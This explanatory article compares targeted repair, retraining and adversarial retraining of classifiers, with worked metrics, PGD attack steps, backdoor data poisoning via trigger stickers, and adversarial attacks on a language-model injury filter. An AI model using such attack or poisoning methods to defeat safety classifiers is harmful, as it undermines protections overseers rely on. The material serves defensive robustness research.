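# Targeted repair of classifier errors compared with retraining and adversarial retraining

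## What counts as a classifier error and how a fix is judged

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a skin lesion "benign" or "malignant", or identify a handwritten digit as a number from 0 to 9. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples instead of programming with explicit rules. Developers learn of some errors only after people have begun to rely on the classifier, and they can then try to fix them in several ways. Retraining means training the model again, from scratch or from its present state, on data that include the errors. Adversarial retraining uses inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to fool the model, and the algorithm generates new ones as the model learns. Targeted repair identifies the cause of particular errors and changes only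 that, whether it is a batch of misleading training images or a few numbers inside the network.

A fix can correct many errors but cause new ones on inputs the classifier previously got right. It can also work well on ordinary inputs and still leave the classifier vulnerable to attack.

### From input to label

To a neural network, an image is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. One common function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, write the step at layer i as

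v(i) = σ( W(i) · v(i−1) ),

where W(i) is the layer's table of weights and σ the non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. SqueezeNet, a fairly small image classifier that they use as an example, has 18 layers and 727,626 adjustable numbers.

During training, an algorithm searches for weights that make a loss small over the training examples. The loss is a formula, chosen by the developer, that gives a large value when the score of the correct class is low. Suppose a network gives a lesion a score of 2 for "benign" and 1 for "malignant". The standard conversion turns these scores into probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the lesion is malignant, the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class) is 1.31. If the probability for "malignant" were 95%, the loss would be 0.05. The algorithm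 works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The loss does not specify which features of the image the decision should depend on, so the model can use any feature that predicts the label. The training target is also a total over all examples. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* that this leaves the model's behaviour on any specific input unconstrained, so a new version can have a lower error rate than the old one and still fail on inputs that the old one got right.

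### Four causes of error

The most obvious cause of classifier errors is a lack of relevant training data. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 35,000 images of skin growths, froze its weights, and then fitted a simple classifier on top of it for each new test. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 0.62 on the kinds of growth the network had been trained on. It was 0.21 on a collection dominated by conditions largely absent from the training images, such as eczema and skin infections. The two tests differ slightly in the number of classes, but that difference is far too small to explain the drop. The network's internal features barely separated the unfamiliar diseases from one another, so accuracy was low even though the simple classifier had been fitted to the new categories. *Disparities in Dermatology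 AI* (2021) had reported that existing skin classifiers did worse on a more varied set of images, with uncommon diseases and dark skin tones both contributing. Kunwor and colleagues found that the disease mix mattered more in their own tests.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. In a widely used archive of skin images, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found coloured calibration patches in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. They trained a standard classifier on these data, then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images without covering the lesions. The share of cancers the classifier caught fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. More images of the same kind would not have helped, because the patch would still have predicted "benign".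 According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), training tends to pick up such features because they are often easier to learn than the relevant ones and can be less noisy in the data at hand.

An attacker can also plant a false cue deliberately. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that a hidden trigger makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) illustrates this with an attacker who adds a yellow sticker to a small percentage of the training images and labels them "parrot". The trained model then classifies other things as parrots when they carry the sticker. Physical objects can also be triggers, and *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tests seven common ones. The model still labels images without the trigger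 correctly, so testing it on ordinary images doesn't reveal the backdoor. A backdoor is technically a deliberate shortcut, but in practice it differs from other shortcuts because an adversary chose the cue and had reason to hide it from the developer.

An attacker creates an adversarial example by altering an input at the time of use, which requires no access to the training data. The change is often too small for a person to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original but receives the wrong class. The paper tested attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, changing each colour value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes reduced one classifier's accuracy to zero, even though it had been designed to resist such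 attacks.

Papers use these terms differently. Sotoudeh and Thakur show a photograph of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet classified as a sea lion with 99% confidence. The photograph comes from a dataset named Natural Adversarial Examples, but nobody had altered it, so in the terms used here the error is an ordinary mistake. The causes of errors also overlap in practice. For example, a person who deliberately holds a coloured patch next to a lesion is attacking the model through a shortcut that arose by accident.

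### Retraining and fine-tuning as the baseline

The obvious way to fix a known error is to add the misclassified input, with its correct label, to the training data and train again. Full retraining uses the whole enlarged dataset, while fine-tuning continues from the current weights, usually briefly and on little data. Both repeat the procedure that produced the classifier, so a more elaborate repair is worth using only if it improves on them.

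There is a good case for adjusting all of a model's weights together. You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared sixteen methods on five image datasets and found that those working on the whole model generally corrected more errors than those editing single layers or neurons. They suggest that global adjustment preserves the way neurons work in combination, while changing a few neurons can disrupt it and fit the repair too closely to the errors being corrected. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with how networks compute, since the effect of each weight depends on the others.

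Retraining also avoids the risk of a wrong diagnosis because it does not need one. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that fine-tuning on a small number of trusted, clean images greatly weakened backdoors across a range of models, even though the defender had no specific knowledge of how the attacker had planted them. Retraining can likewise address gaps in the data without a diagnosis. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a diverse set of skin images narrowed the performance gap between lesions that stand out from the surrounding skin and those that do not.

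Very few labels are sometimes enough. Kunwor and colleagues fitted a simple classifier on top of networks already trained on broad dermatological material, and ten labelled examples per category matched or beat the result from the full training set. With the same number of examples, the cancer-trained network stayed at 0.19. They kept the networks' own weights frozen, so fine-tuning those weights might have rescued the weaker model. Still, the claim that labels suffice holds best where the network already separates the cases in question and lacks only the final classifier.

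The standard worry about fine-tuning is forgetting. The same weights serve all inputs, so training on only the recent errors can make the model worse on other inputs, and nothing in the loss function penalises this. Sotoudeh and Thakur call it "drawdown". Retraining on the full data reduces the risk, but they list other obstacles: the original data may be private or lost, training even SqueezeNet takes days or weeks, and the new run can make arbitrary changes and introduce new mistakes. Results also depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. When one setting fails, another may still work, so developers may have to try many. These problems are real, though Sotoudeh and Thakur had reason to state them forcefully because they were presenting an alternative to retraining.

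A developer can reduce the forgetting without abandoning retraining. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced a method that adds a second term to the loss. This term penalises the new model for departing from the old model's scores, more heavily on inputs that the old model classified correctly. The method still adjusts all the model's weights and requires no theory of why the errors occurred.

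### Counting what a fix does

Let x₁ to x_N be the test inputs and y₁ to y_N their correct labels. Write f for the classifier before the fix and g for the classifier after it. The repair rate is the share of originally wrong inputs that the fixed model gets right:

repair rate = (number of i with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) ÷ (number of i with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ)

The negative flip rate counts the damage. It is the share of all test inputs that were right before the fix and are wrong after it:

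negative flip rate = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and g(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) ÷ N

The denominators differ, and papers don't always report them carefully. You et al. give a formula for the repair rate that divides by all N test inputs, but they report a repair rate of 27.3% for a digit classifier that was 97.9% accurate before repair. The classifier got only 2.1% of its test inputs wrong, so 27.3% makes sense only as a share of those errors.

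Suppose a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 test inputs right. Fix A corrects 200 of the 1,000 errors but makes 150 correct decisions wrong. Fix B corrects 60 errors and makes 5 correct decisions wrong.

| | Before | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9,000 | 9,050 | 9,055 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.55% |
| Errors corrected | – | 200 | 60 |
| Repair rate | – | 20% | 6% |
| Right decisions broken | – | 150 | 5 |
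| Negative flip rate | – | 1.5% | 0.05% |

Fixes A and B give nearly the same accuracy, with B marginally ahead. But A corrects more than three times as many errors as B, and it also turns thirty times as many correct predictions into errors. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it measures only the net result. The change in accuracy equals the repair rate times the old error rate, minus the negative flip rate. For A, repairing 20% of a 10% error rate adds 2 percentage points, and a negative flip rate of 1.5% reduces the gain to 0.5 points.

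Which fix is better depends on the use. You et al. give the case of doctors who are used to a diagnostic model and know roughly where it fails. New failures on familiar kinds of cases can lead them to misdiagnose, and 150 of these may be worse than the 200 old ones they had learned to watch for. But B leaves 940 of the 1,000 errors in place, so it achieves little if the purpose was to remove them.

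Negative flip rates need more caution when compared between different classifiers, because the rate can never exceed the new model's total error rate. A very accurate model will therefore have a low one. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) proposes dividing the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate, which gives the proportion of the new model's errors that the update caused. For A that is 150 of 950, or 16%, and for B it is 5 of 945, or about 0.5%.

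These figures mean little if a fix is scored on the same inputs that guided it, since a model can memorise them. You et al. kept separate sets for repair and testing, and note that some earlier studies used part of the test data for repair.

The attack success rate needs one more piece of notation. Let xᵢ′ be the altered version of xᵢ that an attack produces against the fixed model. A common form of the measure is

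attack success rate = (number of i with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ and g(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ) ÷ (number of i with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

Here, an attack succeeds only when it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and the attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of inputs that were right beforehand. You et al. use the same count but divide it by all N test inputs. If an attack defeats 3,620 of fix A's 9,050 right answers, the first convention gives 40% and theirs gives 36.2%. Under their convention, a model's attack success rate can also fall because the model has become less accurate, since a model that is right on only 60% of inputs can never score above 60%. For backdoors, the measure is usually the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the meaning of "attack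 success rate" also shifts between and even within studies of language models.

### Two meanings of "no new weakness"

A developer who reports that a fix opened no new weakness may mean either that the model makes no new errors on inputs drawn from the same source as before, or that an attacker who is free to choose the inputs can't find any new errors. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

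Random testing can give an upper bound on a classifier's failure rate for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) describes it as very accurate for large n. If a repaired classifier passes 420,000 random tests with no failures, its failure rate is at most about 7 per million, with the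 same confidence.

The bound applies to inputs drawn at random from the same source as the tests, and gives no assurance about inputs that somebody has chosen. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, which by the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below about 0.15 per million. Errors were still found by an attack that moved a point along the surface of its own sphere, so that every point it reached was a legitimate input that random sampling could have produced. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was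 1.25 apart.

The spheres are artificial, and when Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors. Real images have far more dimensions, but their geometry is much less regular. The same arithmetic still applies to them, so a set of errors can be too small for random tests to hit and yet lie close to almost every input.

Angioni and colleagues measure whether updating a model makes it newly vulnerable to attack on individual inputs. They count a "robustness negative flip" when an attack on an input fails against the old model but an attack on the same input succeeds against the new one. They compute the attack afresh for each model. This matters because replaying the old adversarial examples would show only whether the new model resists attacks built for the old one. With fresh attacks, they found that image classifiers with better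 overall robustness than their predecessors still failed on some inputs where the predecessors had resisted attack.

When even a freshly computed attack fails, there may be no error within reach, or the fix may have disabled the search without removing the error. Most attacks follow gradients, the same directions of change that training uses, so a defence that makes the gradients useless will look strong against them. Testing a fix therefore requires an adaptive attack, one designed against the fixed model with knowledge of the fix. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018 and found that seven relied on making gradients useless. Attacks designed for the purpose defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen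 more defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that such tests cannot be automated, since each defence needs its own. A failed attack establishes very little about security, although a single successful one is enough to refute a claim of it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence as of May 2026 satisfactorily combined scalability, provable guarantees and robustness in practice.

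A fix can get a misleadingly high score even on a respected standard test. One recent defence gives each real class a dummy partner and trains the model to assign adversarial examples to the dummy partner of their true class. The system then converts any dummy class back into the real one before giving its answer. AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, lowers only the score of the true class, so the model assigns the altered image to the dummy partner and the system still returns the correct label. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that lowers both scores at once. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit on how far each pixel could change, this attack reduced the defended model's measured accuracy under attack from 58.61% to 29.52%.

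## The case for adversarial retraining

A developer's list of known errors is only a sample, often an unrepresentative one, of the errors a classifier can make. The network trained on concentric spheres passed 20 million random tests, yet an attack found errors close to its ordinary inputs. Supporters of adversarial retraining conclude that, instead of working from the list, the developer should decide which changes an attacker might make to an input, search for the most harmful one, train on the result, and search again as the model changes. Most researchers call this adversarial training, whether the model starts from random weights or from existing ones.

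Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave this view its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They objected that earlier defences did not make clear which attacks the defended model could withstand. They instead start by specifying exactly which changes the model must tolerate. If the loss is small for every change in that set, the set contains no adversarial examples, even for attacks not yet invented. Like ordinary retraining, the method needs no diagnosis.

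### The worst case as a training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is one of them, and E is the average over inputs. For images, S usually contains every change that moves each colour value by at most a small limit, ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

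Suppose a classifier multiplies an input's two coordinates by the weights 2 and −1, adds the products, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.2), whose correct label is positive, scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by up to 0.3 lowers the first, because its weight is positive, and raises the second, because its weight is negative. Each shift lowers the score by 0.3 times the size of the weight, for a total of 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9. The altered input (0.2, 0.5) scores −0.1, so the classifier no longer labels it positive.

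With weights of (2, −0.2), the original input scores 0.96. The same attacker can now take away only 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.66, which leaves 0.30, and the label holds. In general, the worst-case score of a positive input is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − ε( |w₁| + |w₂| ).

The larger a weight is, the more an attacker can change the classifier's output by altering the corresponding coordinate. Training on worst-case inputs therefore keeps a large weight only where the coordinate improves classification enough to justify that risk, and it loses some accuracy where a coordinate was informative but easy to manipulate.

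The example also shows why the attack has to run again as the model learns. If training pushed the second weight past zero to 0.2, the attacker would lower the second coordinate instead of raising it. The worst input would then be (0.2, −0.1), with a score of 0.38. The old adversarial example would score 0.50 and make the model look safer than it is.

### Projected gradient descent

In a linear classifier, one step is enough to find the worst input, because the effect of each coordinate is the same everywhere. In a neural network the effect changes as the input moves, so the attack has to take small steps and check the direction after each one. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

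x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) )

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, α is the step size, and Π is the operation that returns the image to the permitted range. For example, a single colour value might be 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

1. The attack starts from a random point within the limits. The colour value may lie anywhere between 92 and 108, so suppose it starts at 103.
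2. With the weights held fixed, the attack works out for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. It moves every colour value by 2 in the harmful direction. If that direction is up, 103 becomes 105.
4. It pulls back any value that has crossed its limit. After two more upward steps the value would be 109, so the projection returns it to 108.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the training algorithm receives the altered image with its original label and adjusts the weights in the usual way.

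Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps with these settings on CIFAR-10. Danskin's theorem supports the weight update that follows. Under certain conditions, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. Networks with ReLU units don't strictly meet these conditions, and PGD finds the worst input only approximately, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

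The argument depends on PGD coming close to the true maximum loss, since a model trained on the second-worst change may still fail on the worst. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, while accepting that rare, more harmful changes might exist. The evidence for the protection is therefore experimental, which is weaker than a mathematical proof.

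Their experiments also showed that adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large enough network. When they trained with a single-large-step attack instead of PGD, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that attack produced but stayed defenceless against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every input, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

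Where both conditions held, the gains were large. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a single-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network was 98.8% accurate on unaltered digits and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was 87.3% accurate without an attack and 45.8% accurate under 20-step PGD. The attack was weaker when the attacker couldn't see that network and built adversarial examples on an independently trained copy, which left accuracy at 64.2%. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and publicly invited others to attack their models. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and found that their adversarial training was one of two that did not rely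 on giving attackers useless gradients.

### Robust accuracy on image benchmarks

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard. The same method, MeanSparse, led on all three datasets:

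| Dataset | Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |

The last column is the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturned, calculated from the two columns before it. The attacker's limit for ImageNet is half as large, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 percentage points since 2017, and the true gain is probably a little larger because AutoAttack is a harder test than 20-step PGD. But the newest model that Bunzel found on the leaderboard in July 2026 dated from 2024, so the leading scores had not changed for about two years.

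The final improvement that set these records involved no retraining. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took the best adversarially trained models, froze their weights and inserted a filter before each non-linear function. The filter replaces any value close to its average over the training images with that average. They theorize that small variations around the average, which an attacker can exploit, carry little information about the label. The filter raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, a gain of 1.57 percentage points. The gains were 2.11 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.56 on ImageNet, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

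These last gains deserve more caution than the earlier ones because the filter passes no gradient for the values it flattens. The same feature made tests of several earlier defences misleading. AutoAttack includes an attack that works without gradients, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

The 73.71% beneath the CIFAR-10 record came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a large network on 500 million images, about seven in eight of which came from image generators. To find out how much further this approach could go, they trained eight sizes of network on datasets of five sizes and fitted a formula to the results. In its simplest form, for synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

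L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss, N the number of adjustable weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and α here is no longer the PGD step size. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but E remains however much the developer spends. The fitted formula implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90%. Even approaching that level by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing.

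Part of this ceiling comes from invalid images in the test. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had left no clear object or had made the object look like another class. If people could label all the images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human figure rises to 96.46%.

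Three colleagues are a very small sample, so the exact human figure is uncertain. But the exercise shows that some changes in S alter the correct label at the standard CIFAR-10 limit, although the objective is usually applied as if none did. Training a model to keep the old label on such images would teach it to misclassify them. The benchmark therefore understates how well adversarial retraining works, although a gap of about 17 points between the network and people remains on the valid images.

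### Attacks that the model did not train on

The objective covers only the changes in S, but real attackers can choose others. In their MNIST experiments, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against attacks that could change each pixel only by a limited amount. The network also resisted attacks that instead limited the overall size of the change. However, its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks went slightly past the per-pixel limit.

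*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tried a wider range of attacks on ImageNet models, including simulated snow, fog and elastic distortion. Training against changes of limited overall size raised the average robustness score from 14.0 to 50.7. Scores improved substantially against every attack except fog, even though some attacks looked nothing like the training examples. This is good evidence that adversarial retraining can teach a model something more general than resistance to one algorithm. However, the average was still far below the highest scores against the individual attacks, which were all above 80.

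Adding a second kind of attack to the training hardly narrowed the gap. Training against both attacks with per-pixel limits and attacks with overall limits used twice as much computing and raised the average only to 50.9. Both kinds make small changes to pixel values, so this result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from adding a very different attack.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning helped a common type of image network generalise across structural variations but not across changes in colour. It also compared 36 vision models under six categories of attack that required no access to their weights. On average, a tenfold increase in model size reduced attack success by 13.4%, but a tenfold increase in training data reduced it by only 3.2%, so adding ordinary data is a weak substitute for adversarial training.

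For a developer who wants to harden an existing model, the choice of starting weights also matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained image models on six datasets, using 7,200 measurements. Each model was trained against one kind of attack, which could change each pixel by at most 4/255. It was then tested against that attack, attacks that limited the change in two other ways, and eleven everyday corruptions such as blur, snow and heavy compression. Models with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best if they received enough fine-tuning. When compute was limited, models that had already been through adversarial training clearly did best. Adjusting all the weights worked better overall than adjusting only the last layer.

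The same benchmark compares two versions of the training objective. The first is the one Mądry and colleagues used, which trains only on altered images. The second, called TRADES, adds two terms together:

loss on the original image + β × (difference between the model's answers to the original and altered images)

The constant β sets how much training emphasizes consistency under attack relative to correct answers on ordinary images. TRADES did better overall, most clearly in the larger models. All the models had fewer than 100 million weights and all the datasets were small, so the ranking may not hold for larger systems.

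In malware detection, protection against one attack barely carried over to another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares training against PGD with training against MalGuise, an attack that searches for harmful sequences of changes to a program. Each kind of training helped against its own attack, but detectors trained against MalGuise gained no protection against PGD, and those trained against PGD did not consistently resist MalGuise. Allowing larger PGD changes during training didn't reliably help either.

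Supporters can reply that a developer should choose S to match what attackers can do, and treat any wider protection as a bonus. That is reasonable when the attacker's options are easy to describe. Choosing S this way is much harder for a text classifier, because an attacker can write anything.

### People as attackers

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried adversarial retraining on this kind of problem. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) focuses on systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. Such failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary training data, in which case ordinary training doesn't correct them. The researchers reasoned that if attacks covered enough of the dangerous inputs, training on those attacks would push the model to avoid the failures.

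The experiment used a harmless task as a stand-in for one where failure would be catastrophic. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to block any new sentence in which a character was injured. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier passed as safe. The classifier was a language model with 304 million weights, fine-tuned on 166,210 passages built from fan fiction. Contractors had labelled about 10% of these passages injurious.

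Three rounds of attack followed, and after each one the team trained a new classifier with the new examples added. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries and could submit one if the classifier scored it below 0.05, a score that indicated an injury was very unlikely. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and the team kept the 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier also got wrong.

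For the third round, the contractors had a software tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score, using the same kind of gradient as PGD. Clicking on a word brought up possible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. The contractor decided whether the passage still described an injury. This check kept the correct label the same, as the limit on pixel changes does for images. The round added 4,904 training examples.

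To measure the effect, the team timed contractors as they looked for new failures in the original classifier and in the one trained on all three rounds. The average times per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, were:

| | Original classifier | After adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

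The team removed one original passage for each adversarial example it added, so all the classifiers trained on the same number of passages. The improvement therefore came from the kind of data rather than the amount. The final classifier also resisted attacks written against the earlier ones. Attacks written against the final classifier fooled the earlier ones almost as well, which suggests that the earlier classifiers already had most of its remaining weaknesses.

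Ziegler and colleagues found that adversarial retraining did not make their classifier worse on ordinary data. Of 100,033 new passages, 2,447 were injurious, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Both were set to be very cautious, so the original also blocked 25.5% of the harmless passages and the final one blocked 24.5%. This did little harm to the stories, because the language model could generate another sentence. Human judges preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

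With only two misses on each side, the true miss rate could have halved or doubled without the test detecting it. Although the classifier missed fewer than one in a thousand injuries in ordinary passages, a contractor with a simple tool could still make it fail within half an hour. This supports the argument for looking beyond the errors that turn up in normal use. But the method was far from eliminating such errors, since doubling the attacker's time is only a modest obstacle for anyone determined.

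The failures that contractors found in the final classifier seemed milder than those in the original. One of the worst in the original involved a character losing a hand, while one of the worst in the final version only implied that someone's father had died. But a single researcher rated just ten examples per classifier, and members of the research team later used the tool to find more blatant failures than the contractors had.

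Ziegler and colleagues presented the project as exploratory and called for stronger and more varied attacks. They expected larger classifiers to do much better but still have much the same problem, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

### Automated attacks on text classifiers

Contractors are slow, and later research has used automated attacks to study the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested text classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion weights on six tasks, including detecting spam and recognising positive film reviews. Their main attack adds ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a text, then repeatedly uses gradients to choose better replacements for them. Nobody has to check each result, because the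 original text stays intact and the added tokens rarely change the correct label.

Adversarial retraining protected these classifiers more dependably than increasing their size did. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, making the model more than 50 times larger increased the attack success rate. With adversarial retraining, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of protection, and they were often more resistant to a kind of attack that had not been part of their training. They still needed more computation overall, because each example takes more to process in a larger model.

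Attackers still had the advantage at every model size tested. When the developer doubled the computing used for adversarial retraining, the attacker needed less than twice as much computing as before to restore the old success rate. This gap shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

Canale (2026) reanalysed their public data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* to estimate how much computing a fixed level of protection requires. For one of their two model families, the computing needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power 0.60. At that rate, a classifier ten times larger needs about four times as much computing for adversarial retraining, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6 times. The computing needed for the original training grows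 faster, so protection against a given attack takes up a smaller share of the total in larger models. That is encouraging for developers who face an attacker with a fixed budget, but it doesn't help against one who can keep increasing their budget.

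## The case for retraining guided by explanations of the errors

Developers can use adversarial retraining without knowing why a classifier fails. Some researchers think this approach ignores useful information. In the skin-lesion archive, for example, coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. A developer who knows about the patches can collect malignant images that contain them, penalise the model for relying on that part of the picture, or design an attack that pastes patches next to tumours. Each option still retrains the model, but the developer uses the explanation of the error to choose the training data or penalty.

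People or software can supply the explanation. An attribution method scores how much each pixel, or each unit inside the network, contributed to a prediction. A heatmap is a map of these scores.

### Choosing new training images

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) uses heatmaps to sort errors by their likely cause. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed it with a company that makes car sensors, and describe it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). One of the company's classifiers sorts images of drivers' eyes into eight gaze directions. It misclassified 5,371 of 132,630 test images, too many for engineers to examine one by one.

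HUDD's heatmaps cover the network's internal units, which are less sensitive than pixels to details such as the background. The method starts from the score of the class that the network chose and passes it back through the layers. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

R(j) = Σ over k of [ z(j,k) ÷ Σ over i of z(i,k) ] × R(k)

R(k) is the relevance of unit k in the higher layer, and z(j,k) is what unit j in the layer below contributed to it. If unit k has a relevance of 10 and receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two units, those units get 7.5 and 2.5. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

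1. HUDD computes heatmaps for all the misclassified test images and measures how far apart each pair is.
2. It merges similar images into clusters, layer by layer, and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.
3. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster to see what they have in common.
4. The engineers collect or simulate a large pool of new images. HUDD picks the ones whose heatmaps are closest to the clusters, taking about 30 new images for every 100 errors in a cluster.
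5. The engineers label these images. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes of error count as much as common ones.
6. The network trains again from its present weights, on the original data plus the new images.

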